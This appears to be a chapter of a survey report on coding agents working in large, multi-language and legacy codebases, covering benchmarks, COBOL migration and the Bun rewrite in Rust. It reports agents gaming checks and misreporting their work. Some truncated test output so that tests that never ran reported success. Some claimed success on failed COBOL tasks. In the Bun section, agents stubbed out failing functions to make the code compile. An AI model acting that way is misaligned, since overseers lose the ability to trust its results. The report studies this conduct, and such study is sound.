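Instruction files also need upkeep, but few teams maintain them. In the private company repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, 73.8% of files that configure AI tools never changed after being added. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) cite a check of 356 repositories, which found that 23% had instruction files with possibly outdated references to code.

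Mehtiyev and colleagues then tested the effect of outdated lines. They took three such lines from real projects and had two models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. In one project, the file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the system report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix tested nothing.

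The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run despite the outdated test command, though Sonnet made about two more tool calls than with the correct command, an increase of a third. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem. Removing the line did not reduce Sonnet's tool calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. The other two outdated lines did no measurable harm, and agents never followed one of them because their tasks did not require it.

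An outdated path in an instruction file soon produces an error, but an outdated convention may not. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu, who built 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the style of the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the instruction file in 90.1% of the scored choices. Adding one sentence that told agents to prioritize the existing code reversed this tendency.

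### What happens as codebases grow

How much a system's size affects an agent's work depends on the task. To assess a system, the agent has to find a few relevant places and reach a judgement. To modify it, the agent must also find what depends on those places. To build a system, the agent has to write every part and make the parts fit together, so the work grows with the size of the result.

VEX-Bench tests how well agents assess security warnings. In each case, a scanner has warned that a project uses a library with a known flaw, and the agent must decide whether the flaw affects the project and, if not, why. Shi and colleagues, from Purdue University and Red Hat, collected 75 cases from 35 open-source projects in Go, Python and Java. They sorted the cases by size and scored overlapping groups of 25, which ranged from about 44,000 to 1.9 million lines. The score, F1, penalises both missed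 flaws and false alarms.

On the largest projects, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5%, and neither model's score fell much as project size increased. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2% on the smallest projects to 71.0% on the largest. The strong models did not need to read whole projects. Assuming 10 tokens per line, the median project contains 2.7 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 used an average of about 300,000 per case.

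DeepSeek's 12.2-point fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 22 of the 75 cases involved a flaw that affected the project, or about seven per group if they were evenly spread, so a few errors can change a group's score a lot. DeepSeek's F1 over all 75 cases also had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across three runs, almost as large as the fall. The groups may also differ in language, since the Java projects were much larger than the Go ones.

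Large projects had a clearer effect on the explanations. All the models were worse at giving the right reason than at giving the right verdict, and their scores for reasons varied more in the largest projects. Reviewers who check an agent's verdict by reading its explanation could rely less on that check in those projects.

LoCoBench-Agent, a benchmark from Salesforce, covers modification as well as assessment. Its 8,000 scenarios include debugging, adding features and auditing security, in ten languages and in codebases of 10,000 to one million tokens. Salesforce reports that some models with 128,000-token windows outperformed models with million-token windows because they managed their context better. It also reports that every agent it tested faced a trade-off between understanding a codebase thoroughly and working quickly. Salesforce's summary gives no scores by codebase size, so it does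 not show how steeply performance falls as codebases grow. The largest codebases in the benchmark hold only about 300,000 lines, by Salesforce's estimate.

The 12 less popular projects in Gloaguen and colleagues' 2026 tests are closer to the size of a company system, with 3,337 files on average and up to 26,602. The human-written changes that the agents had to match covered only 2.5 files and 119 lines on average. A repair can therefore stay small even in a very large system, though the number of places it might affect can grow with the system.

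Building shows by far the steepest decline. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) removed the code behind the public interface of each of 522 Python packages and asked agents to rebuild it. A score of 1 means the rebuilt package passes as many of the original tests as the original did, and 0 means it does no better than an empty package. The table shows the results by size.

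| Average number of modules | Mean of 13 models | GPT-5.6-terra, the best of the 13 | Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-terra with reusable components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.393 | 0.525 | 0.543 | 0.686 |
| 19 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.394 | 0.583 |
| 31 | 0.146 | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.483 |
| 71 | 0.086 | 0.206 | 0.190 | 0.409 |
| 119 | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.338 |

Small errors add up when every part has to work with the others. If an agent got each module right 98% of the time, it would get every module right in 89% of six-module packages but only 9% of 119-module packages. Someone repairing an existing system, however, starts with thousands of modules that already work together.

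The table's bands do not reflect size alone, because Jin and colleagues also counted packages with more tests as harder. The last column shows scores with their remedy, a library of tested components that a model adapts to each new package. Some components came from the repositories the agents were rebuilding. Without those, the score for the largest packages was 0.221, still well above 0.129. Agents seem to build large systems better when they can start from working parts.

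### Size, or finding the right code?

Size is itself the obstacle when an agent builds a codebase, but when a strong agent changes existing code, its difficulties usually begin after it has found a relevant file. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents worked with at least one file from the human fix in 97% of cases. In the Ansible repair that Sepidband and colleagues traced, the agent also did nearly all its work after finding the right file.

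Khatri examined the attempts that failed only a few tests and attributed the failures to programming errors rather than missing knowledge of the repository. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired. It worked in the right part of the code but chose the wrong design, which waited for a request to fail and then tried again. But Khatri excluded very large repositories, so this explanation may not apply to a system of several million lines.

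Finding one relevant file is also easier than finding every place a change affects. An agent can usually confirm that it has found the cause of a fault, because the fault disappears when it edits the code. It has no similar way to confirm that it has found every caller of the code it changed. The tests in these studies run inside one repository, so they would not fail if the change broke a phone app in another repository.

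On this evidence, supporters of full delegation are largely right that strong agents can navigate code that exceeds their context window. Supporters of human approval worry about missed links, and that concern remains open because none of these studies checked for damage outside the repository. Supporters of oversight through checks expect agents to need a guide, but the results support only a short one. An engineer who knows about the phone app would probably help more by adding one line about it to the instruction file than by describing every directory.

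## Changes that span several languages or repositories

A phone app that depends on a website's login code usually sits in its own repository and is often written in another language. Changes that span languages and repositories combine three difficulties. The model may be weaker in one of the languages. Code in one language may call code in another within the same program, with no compiler to check the call. A change may also need compatible edits in several repositories, each with its own tests and releases.

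### One renamed field

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a SQL database, and a Java service reads them and sends them to a web page written in TypeScript. A programmer asks an agent to rename the field "custRef" to "customerId". The Java part is easy, because the compiler rejects any file that still uses the old name. The Java tests pass, because they use a stand-in for the database.

The web page defines its own order type, which still contains "custRef". The rest of the page's code matches that type, so the TypeScript compiler reports no errors. The page's tests also pass because they use a saved copy of an old order. Once the new service is running, it sends "customerId", but the page still reads "custRef", so the customer sees a blank space. The database mismatch is easier to notice because the service requests a column that does not exist and gets an error.

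Even if an agent edits all three places correctly, releasing the changes in the wrong order can cause an outage. Renaming the column first breaks the old service, which is still running, and releasing the new service first breaks the page. Teams usually avoid this by adding the new name beside the old one, switching all the code that uses the field to the new name, and then deleting the old one. The rename then takes several releases, and no single test run covers the service, the page and the database unless someone has built one.

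### Languages that models handle less well

Li and colleagues used their automated pipeline to build SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, a benchmark of 1,077 tasks from 431 open-source repositories. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on larger development tasks in large systems. In the table, the first two score columns show the share of MultiLang tasks that each model solved using the same harness, SWE-agent. The last column shows the share of LoLBench's target tests that passed, averaged over 28 agents.

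| Language | MultiLang, GPT-5.5 | MultiLang, DeepSeek V4 Pro | LoLBench, 28 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 50.0% | 39.2% | 6.0% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 47.5% | 36.8% | 21.7% (TypeScript only) |
| C# | 44.9% | 44.9% | Only two tasks |
| C and C++ | 34.8% | 24.2% | 48.5% |
| Go | 34.7% | 29.6% | 13.5% |
| Rust | 28.1% | 34.4% | 46.3% |

For GPT-5.5, the order of languages is almost the reverse of LoLBench's. The choice of projects and tasks probably matters more than how much of a language the model saw in training, which Li and colleagues suggest may affect success. Agents did far better in Rust than in Java on LoLBench, even though one large public collection of code holds about 200 gigabytes of Java and only 12 of Rust, as Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) note in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyCodeEval*, also found that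 the ranking of code-generation methods changed from one language to another.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model run in the same harness, did worst in Java (16.1%) and best in C and C++ (43.8%). Its Java results are consistent with a set of 62 tasks and GPT-5.5's with a set of 102, so the two models may have been tested on different task sets, and the older model's scores add little to the comparison.

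The operating system can matter as much as the language. GPT-5.5 solved 26.7% of the benchmark's 65 Windows-specific tasks, compared with an average of 40.0% across the six language groups on Linux. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 34.8% on Linux to 21.7% on Windows, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same on both. Agents on Windows more often failed to run the code or reproduce the fault, and less often wrote a wrong fix. Part of the drop may come from the harness, since Li and colleagues had to write a simple one for Windows.

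Agents may also use more tokens in their weaker languages, even when they are no less likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues gave five models 100 programming-contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a less common language. The agents could see and run all the tests. GPT-5.5 solved at least 97 of the problems in every language, but on the same problem it produced 30% more output tokens in Java and OCaml than in Python, and 36% more in Rust. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 16 to 28%. The other models' accuracy was also similar across languages, except that the small open model Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml.

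The agents spent more effort on repairs in OCaml than in Java. Program length explains little of the difference, since the three open models' final solutions were about as long in both languages. Gemma once kept the same algorithm through 14 unsuccessful revisions because it could not get the OCaml to compile. Stronger models sometimes avoided this by working in Python first. Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns exploring one problem in Python, then wrote an OCaml solution that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt.

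These were short, self-contained problems with complete tests, so an agent could find its mistakes and, with extra work, correct them. An agent has less chance to do that in an old system with few tests. MultiLang, LoLBench and this study also don't cover COBOL, the language of many old business systems.

### Boundaries inside one program

A foreign function interface lets code in one language call functions written in another. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications* (2026), programmers typically use one to reach an existing library or a low-level part of the operating system. Android apps use one to connect Java with C or C++. *JANUS* (2026), which uses agents to generate test programs for such code, explains that Android can match a Java method to its C function through a naming convention when the app loads. In that case, renaming only the Java method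 breaks the link without causing a compiler error.

A text search will often find the C function, because its name contains the Java method's name. Working out what the C code requires is harder, because the agent has to read both the C code and the Java code that calls it. Conventional analysis tools help only partly. For example, *Towards Analyzing N-language Polyglot Programs* (2026) describes extending one promising method beyond two languages as future work.

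Another approach is to give the agent a map of how the project's build fits together. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai, 2026) describes a map that lists the parts the build produces, the language of each, the outside packages they use, the tests that cover them, and how the parts depend on each other. An ordinary program extracts these facts from the build files, so the same project always gives the same map. The maps in the study averaged about 5,200 tokens, and the largest was about 15,000.

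The researchers asked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex 30 questions about each of eight projects, with and without the map. A typical question was which parts would be affected if a given part failed to build. The map cut the average time by 53.9%. It raised accuracy by an average of 17.7% in the four multi-language projects and 6.6% in the four single-language ones, measured relative to each project's accuracy without the map.

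That contrast is weaker than it looks. Agents without the map already answered 93% of questions correctly in the single-language projects, compared with 80% in the multi-language ones, so there was less room to improve. The map actually removed a larger share of wrong answers in the single-language projects, about 88% compared with 69% in the multi-language ones. Seven of the eight projects were also synthetic, and the researchers wrote five of the maps by hand because their extractor supports only one build system, CMake.

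A map can also lead an agent to stop too early. In four cases, Cursor answered a question correctly without the map and incorrectly with it. In one, it listed the parts that depended directly on a failed package but missed those that depended on it indirectly. It found them all once the researchers told it to follow every link. The map also describes the build rather than the data passing through it, so it would not show that the shop's web page reads a field called "custRef".

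### Changes that must agree across repositories

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tests changes of this kind with 171 tasks from 165 open-source repositories in 13 languages. Nearly all the tasks involve two repositories. In one task, a login service merged several cookies into a single line, so users could not log in. The service had to keep the cookies as a list, and a second program that forwards web traffic had to send each cookie separately.

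To confirm that both changes were necessary, the researchers ran the target tests on all four combinations of old and corrected versions of the two repositories. They kept a task only if the tests passed with both corrections and failed in the other three cases. The agents received the right repositories at the start, so they did not have to discover which ones a change affected.

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, solving 58.5% of the tasks. It solved 70 of the 116 single-language tasks (60.3%) and 30 of the 55 multi-language ones (54.5%), a gap of 5.8 percentage points. If the true success rate were the same for both, the standard error of the gap would be:

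√(0.585 × 0.415 × (1/116 + 1/55)) = 0.081, or 8.1 points

The gap is therefore 0.72 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 47% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 22-point disadvantage for multi-language tasks to a 10-point advantage. Detecting a true gap of 5.8 points with 80% probability would take about 1,100 tasks of each kind.

Three of the other four models also scored 2 to 9 points lower on multi-language tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored the same on both kinds of task. All five models attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

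Mismatches between repositories were the most common cause of failure. They include incompatible interfaces and message formats, and the resulting build errors. Chen and colleagues attribute 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures to these mismatches, 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's, 40.7% of GLM-5.3 Flash's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. Unfinished work came second for Claude, GLM and DeepSeek, at 25 to 29%. The remaining failures were regressions, faulty logic and unhandled edge cases. GPT's share is not a whole number of its 71 failures, so the researchers may have classified only some of them.

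The researchers also split each two-repository task in half and asked for a change to only one repository at a time. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% of the halves. If success on the two halves were independent, it would have solved both halves of only about 42% of tasks, well below the 58.5% it solved when given the full tasks. Coordinating the two sides therefore seems to add only a little difficulty. Many of the mismatches may come from changes the model would also get wrong on their own, since even half a change has to fit the other repository.

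### Finding every repository that must change

In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave more of the search to the agent. They searched 1.7 million pull requests from 103 families of related open-source projects and found that about 6% referred explicitly to another repository in the same family. From these they built 120 tasks, half bug fixes and half new features, each requiring changes to two or three repositories. The agent receives one request and a workspace that may hold up to 20 other related repositories. Hidden tests must pass in every repository that needed a change.

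Some of the original tests would have rejected correct solutions, for example because an error message was worded differently. The researchers removed such requirements from the tests for 88 tasks. The table shows the results and groups each model's failures by where the work went wrong. All the models except the first ran in Claude Code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures: missed a necessary change | Failures: identified a change but did not make it | Failures: changed every repository, but not correctly |
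|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 42.5% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 37.5% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.0% | 25.6% | 6.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.5% | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 20.0% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.8% | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex left many tasks partly done. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one repository passed all the tests for the new behaviour while another did not. A reviewer who saw only the pull request for the finished repository would find a complete change with passing tests.

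Sentry, which makes error-reporting tools, has software development kits (SDKs) for several languages, and one task was to implement the same rule in those for Go, Python and Ruby. The agent said, "The target is the Go SDK," and changed only that one, though it read the Python code for reference. In a task involving the Godot game engine and another repository, the agent correctly located the fault in Godot's code but changed only the other repository.

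Another Sentry task shows how an agent's own tests can mislead. One program sends details of a software error to another, called Symbolicator. The task required a structured record, but the agent made both the sender and the receiver use a plain text name. It wrote its tests on the same assumption, and all 18 of Symbolicator's local tests passed. Symbolicator then failed five of the six hidden tests for the new behaviour. In the shop example, an agent could make the same mistake by giving "customerId" the wrong format in both the service and the page.

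Like CrossSWE, WideSWE provides no clear evidence that mixing languages makes changes harder for agents. All seven combinations of model and harness did better on bug fixes involving several language families than on those involving one, though only nine fixes involved several. Results on new features showed no consistent pattern.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether agents do better when they handle one repository at a time. On 89 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 36 when it worked on all the repositories together and 32 when each repository had a separate run with the same request. It solved twelve tasks only when working on the repositories together and eight only in separate runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate runs also used three times as many model calls.

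Separate runs did help with omissions. Of 20 repositories that the agent had wrongly left unchanged in the joint run, 12 passed when it worked on them separately, compared with only five of 53 that it had changed incorrectly. But separate runs could hide information that the agent needed. In an Ansible task, the agent in the joint run read one repository's data model before writing a database query in the other. In the separate run, it had no access to that model and used the wrong table in its query.

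An engineer who knows which repositories share a field could therefore prevent some failures by listing those repositories in the request and having the agent check each one before it finishes. This would do little to prevent errors in changes that do reach every repository. Those errors call for a test that runs both sides together and is based on the agreed format rather than on either side's code. Supporters of oversight through checks predict that such tests would make agents reliable across repositories, but neither benchmark gave agents such a test.

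## Old languages and business rules nobody wrote down

OpenAI estimates that nearly 40% of the world's banks still rely on COBOL, a business language from 1959, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). Even after reading every line of a COBOL program, an agent may have seen little similar code in training and lack any information about the computer the program runs on or why the program works as it does.

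### What the code leaves out

Companies keep most of their COBOL private. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for public COBOL and ended up with 31,492 programs that compiled, about 38.4 million tokens in total. StarCoder2, a general code model, was trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens of source code, roughly 86,000 times as much.

Public COBOL also differs from private COBOL. In *Spec2COBOLRot*, Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (2026) measured 14 payroll programs from a real system, with a median length of 4,660 lines. The longest had 28,387 lines and 1,678 GOTO statements, which jump to another point in the program and make the order of execution hard to follow. On average, the programs left about two thirds of their declared variables unused.

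Many COBOL programs run on a mainframe, a large central computer built to process transactions. Separate software schedules the jobs, stores the files and handles live transactions. A program that calculates interest might depend on the scheduler to run it after the day's payments, though its code doesn't specify that order. Thomas (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, argues that this surrounding system is the hard part of modernization and that translating the code captures almost none of it. Thomas is an executive at IBM, which sells mainframes. He estimates that about 40% of COBOL runs on other computers.

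Other rules exist only in the memories of staff or in the pattern of past results. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecoms system that had exempted certain suspended accounts from a rule for fifteen years. A translation of the system compiled without errors but dropped the exemption.

### One cent of interest

Suppose a bank pays 3.65% interest a year, or 0.01% a day. An account holding $1,280 earns 12.8 cents a day. The bank's COBOL program stores the result in a field with two decimal places. COBOL cuts off any digits that do not fit unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED, so without it the account receives 12 cents instead of 13.

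If the bank adds the interest to the balance only at the end of the year, dropping the fraction of a cent each day gives the customer $43.80. Rounding each day would give $47.45, and the exact figure is $46.72. The missing ROUNDED keyword looks like a bug that rounding would fix to an agent translating the COBOL program into Java.

A programmer may have forgotten the word in 1986, or may have left it out because the account terms say that the bank ignores fractions of a cent. If the omission was deliberate, adding the word would change customers' balances when it shouldn't. It would also halt the year-end run if a separate program recalculates the interest and stops when the totals differ.

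Now suppose the program does round for branches numbered above 700. Those branches came from a bank that this one bought in 1994, and their customers' contracts promised rounding. The code contains the number 700 but not the reason for it. An agent tidying the program could easily apply one rule to every branch.

### Tests that record present behaviour

Characterization tests guard against such changes. Michael Feathers's book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004) popularised the name. An engineer or agent runs the old program on a set of inputs and saves the outputs, then runs the new program on the same inputs and compares the results. For the bank, one test would record 12 cents for a $1,280 account at branch 100, and another 13 cents for the same balance at branch 710. If the agent then applied one rule at every branch, one of the tests would fail.

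Mistral AI built this kind of comparison before its agents began moving an engineering program from Fortran, another old language, to C++. The two versions had to agree on the final results and on intermediate values that the client's reservoir engineers chose. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) similarly recommends that the AI draft tests comparing old and new outputs, and that the company's engineers decide whether those tests are sufficient and which cases an expert should check by hand.

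A characterization test cannot show which behaviour the bank intended. It records 12 cents whether the missing word was a policy or a mistake. If the bank has been underpaying customers since 1986, the test will fail when someone corrects the underpayment. The tests also check only the outputs someone saved for the inputs they chose, so they miss a special rule for 29 February unless one of them uses that date.

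### An agent migrates two modules

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, August 2026) is a case study of an agent tested on a commercial system for managing shopping malls. The system is more than twenty years old and uses Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The researchers chose 12 functions from two modules, one that charges shops for water and energy and one that handles purchasing. The two modules total about 523,000 lines, and the 12 functions about 36,000.

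Alves, who maintains the system, first listed the 160 business rules and 171 database operations in those functions. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6 with a one-million-token context window, then received the old code, a template for the new version and written instructions. It rewrote each function in C# in a single session without human feedback. Alves checked each rule in the new code, ran both versions and compared their database writes.

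The agent carried over 231 of the 331 rules and operations, or 70%. The 12 sessions took 59 minutes and cost $50.29, not counting Alves's work before and after.

| Functions | Rules and operations carried over | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple ones | 68 of 75 | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 |
| Four of medium complexity | 102 of 126 | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 |
| Two complex ones | 61 of 130 | 7 min 38 s | $10.23 |

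Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions. The agent left out 42 items that belonged to neighbouring features such as reports and data imports, 22 database operations, 20 individual rules and 10 connections to other modules. It implemented the other six items incorrectly.

Where a rule sat in the code seems to have mattered more than the length of the function. The agent kept 11 of the 12 rules in a 4,158-line price-negotiation function, where most of the rules were in well-organised files. It kept only four of the six rules in a 926-line brand-management function. One of the two it missed, a filter for invalid brands, was in the code for a screen.

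The most serious omission was the approval step for purchase requests. The old system emails the approvers and keeps the request pending until they approve it. The new version saved the request as open and never sent the email, so a purchase could go ahead without approval. A reviewer reading only the new code would find nothing wrong. A characterization test that recorded each request's status would probably have caught the problem.

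A second engineer independently reviewed the 160 business rules and reached the same total, agreeing with Alves on 149. But the study covers one system, one agent and only two complex functions, and Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models. Human feedback between attempts would probably have raised the score. The 70% also applies only to rules the agent could have read, because Alves compiled the list from the code.

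### How well models handle COBOL

Dau and colleagues found that models read COBOL far better than they write it. They trained an open 14-billion-parameter model further on COBOL to make COBOL-Coder. On 143 short exercises, it translated 83.9% correctly from COBOL to Java, about the same as GPT-4o's 85.3%. From Java to COBOL, it translated 34.9% correctly and GPT-4o 2.2%. On 46 harder tasks modelled on business programs, COBOL-Coder solved two and GPT-4o none. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap between reading and writing may have narrowed since then.

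Three COBOL developers also ranked code from COBOL-Coder, GPT-4 and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written it. They preferred COBOL-Coder for most tasks that involved writing COBOL, but compared the models to junior developers whose first drafts need work. Before using such code in production, they wanted predictable handling of file and database errors, a way to resume a failed job partway through, and an understanding of the data layouts that programs share. The researchers recruited all three through their own network, so the answers are more useful as a list of requirements than as a measure of developer opinion.

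Realistic tasks are harder than short exercises, even when the agent only has to translate out of COBOL. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent in April 2026, and they rarely succeeded in moving COBOL to Java, Rust or C++. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on COBOL overall, solving 34.8% of all the COBOL tasks. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed. In 97% of failures on the benchmark, the agent judged that it had succeeded. The benchmark comes from Factory, which sells a coding agent and reports that it outperforms the model makers' own agents.

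Newer models do better. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) had models translate ten COBOL projects into Java and pass hidden tests. COBOL counts for a quarter of the overall score, so it is possible to work out the COBOL part for the leader in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from its overall score of 69.83% and its 69.8% on other languages:

(69.83 − 0.75 × 69.8) / 0.25 = 69.9%

The same calculation gives about 70% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though the last two passed fewer than 38% of the tests in other languages. The close match suggests that nearly every model failed about three of the ten projects, either because the projects were very hard or because their tests were faulty. Vals AI has since revised the tests. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models also mostly passed the company's own migration tests,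 and that preserving business logic and exact arithmetic is the harder job.

### Whether a fixed procedure helps

Some teams try to make translation more reliable by leaving fewer decisions to the model. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared two setups that used the same models, prompts and tools. In one, ordinary software ran translation, validation and testing in a fixed order, and the model only wrote code. In the other, the model chose each step and decided when to stop, as a coding agent does.

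With three 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fixed procedure matched the original output in 96.1 to 96.9% of test cases, and the model-controlled procedure in 95.8 to 96.4%. The model-controlled procedure more often produced a translation that passed every test (90.6 to 93.7% of runs, against 87.2 to 91.0%), but it used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. Lwin also works at Astrio, the company that hosts the project's code.

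The programs came from a public suite for checking COBOL compilers, so they had complete tests and no surrounding mainframe system. In the paper's totals, the Python versions produced with the fixed procedure passed 9,006 of the suite's checks, against 8,886 for the original COBOL. The paper's figures for individual modules do not add up to the Python total, so the gain may not be real, but if it is, the translations behave differently from the originals. A faithful translation should fail wherever the original fails, since other programs may depend on the fault.

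AgentModernize, Ahmed and Galib's own system, follows four fixed stages to preserve business rules. It lists the rules, turns them into a specification, writes the new code and tests it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system found 92.3% of the rules in eight invented programs, but its code passed only 23.0% of the behaviour tests. Sending the failures back for correction helped with three programs but lowered another's score from 75.8% to 12.1%.

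GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and some of its code did not run, so these scores do not show how well current models perform. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex, a single prompt beat the full procedure. The list of rules may still be useful, because a person who knows the business can correct it before the agent writes any code.

### Reports from banks and governments

Most reports from working systems come from companies that sell the tools, and these reports usually measure speed. Itaú Unibanco, a large Latin American bank, and its contractor GFT say that agents cut the time needed to move scheduled jobs off the mainframe by up to 70%. IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) notes that the companies do not say how long the work took without agents or how many jobs have moved.

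IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes a project at APIS IT, which runs computer systems for Croatia's government. IBM's tool documented mainframe jobs from the early 1990s that had little or no documentation, ten times faster than before. Operators checked the results and judged them 100% accurate. These results were measured, but IBM published them about its own tool, and they cover describing old code rather than changing it safely.

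Thomas cites a social insurance organisation that cut the time to find unnecessary COBOL from about eight hours to 30 minutes. He also says ANZ Bank reduced manual operations by 60%, but he credits "modern DevOps tools" in general, so the figure is weak evidence of AI's effect. Anthropic claims that teams can modernize COBOL "in quarters instead of years" but gives no measured result. Cognition (2026), which sells the agent Devin, lists work for several Fortune 500 companies, including changes to tax ID logic across hundreds of programs.

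The benchmark *LegacyCodeBench* tests how well tools document 200 real COBOL programs. AWS Transform, from Amazon's cloud business, scored 88%, and Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025, scored 90%. Together with the Croatian project, these scores are fair evidence that AI can explain old code. None of the field reports gives an error rate for code that an agent changed.

### What an agent can recover, and what only people know

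An agent can learn a lot about what a system does from past data. If the bank kept its records, an agent could recalculate old interest payments with and without rounding and see which results match the records. The two methods differ whenever the unrounded interest ends in half a cent or more, which should happen about half the time. The chance that 20 random payments would all come out the same either way is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Sorting the payments by branch would then show the exception above 700.

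| Missing knowledge | Where an agent could look | What people must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| How the program rounds | Code and past payments | Whether the bank meant it to round that way |
| Why branches above 700 differ | Change history, old tickets and contracts, if they survive | The reason, if nobody recorded it |
| Whether anyone still uses a program | Job logs for at least a full year | Whether to keep it for audits or emergencies |
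| Who receives an output file | Transfer logs | What the recipient does with it |
| What should happen in a case that has never arisen | Nowhere, if the code does not cover it | The whole question |

Logs and data are least useful for rare events, since a year of logs contains only one year-end run and usually no 29 February. An agent could also mistake a coincidence or an old fault for a business rule, so its findings need evidence that a person can check. Kalohia's *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* describes a system that links each extracted requirement to the code behind it, which makes this check much quicker.

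Supporters of full delegation therefore have a good case that agents can work out what an old system does, though the studies here tested only rules present in the code. But supporters of human approval are right that some of the reasons for a system's rules exist only in people's memories. If nobody at the bank remembers why the branch rule exists, someone there has to decide what the rule should be from now on, which is a decision about contracts and money rather than code.

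The Croatian operators could check the AI's account of their systems because they still ran them. An organisation whose experts are close to retirement would benefit from having an agent document its old programs now, while those experts can still correct the agent's mistakes, even if it has no plans to replace the programs.

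## Moving a whole codebase to another language

An organisation that no longer wants to maintain a program in its old language can rewrite all of it in a new one. Teams long avoided such rewrites because they took years, held up other work, and could produce a program that did only 90% of what the old one did. In 2026 several companies had agents write the new version in days or weeks. The fullest accounts come from Anthropic and GitHub, which both sell the agents they used.

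### Bun: half a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves. Many of Bun's leaks and crashes came from forgetting to release memory or releasing it twice. Rust normally releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it.

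*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude Code and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in May 2026. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner.

He chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, file by file, so that people who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust. At the peak, about 64 agents worked simultaneously. The table shows how he and the agents divided the work.

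| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and a list of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Discussed the guide with Claude for about three hours, then read both documents |
| Trial | Translated three files | Caught two serious problems before they could spread to every file |
| Translation | Translated 1,448 files, with two agents reviewing every line | Stopped agents from undoing one another's work |
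| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors | Stopped agents from emptying functions that would not compile |
| Testing | Cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days, then to none | Limited the memory and processor time that tests could use, and confirmed that the tests were really running |
| Merging | Cleaned up the code | Tried out commands by hand and accepted the change |

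The agents' worst misstep came when Sumner asked them to make every part compile. They replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner changed the instructions rather than the functions, telling reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours. In Morris's terms, Sumner was on the loop because he corrected the process that produced the code.

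Each reviewer was a separate Claude session that saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another library to close, then freed the block itself. The library would have used the block after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault, even though the writer was also Claude. Any faults that both the writer and reviewer missed would not appear in a list of catches.

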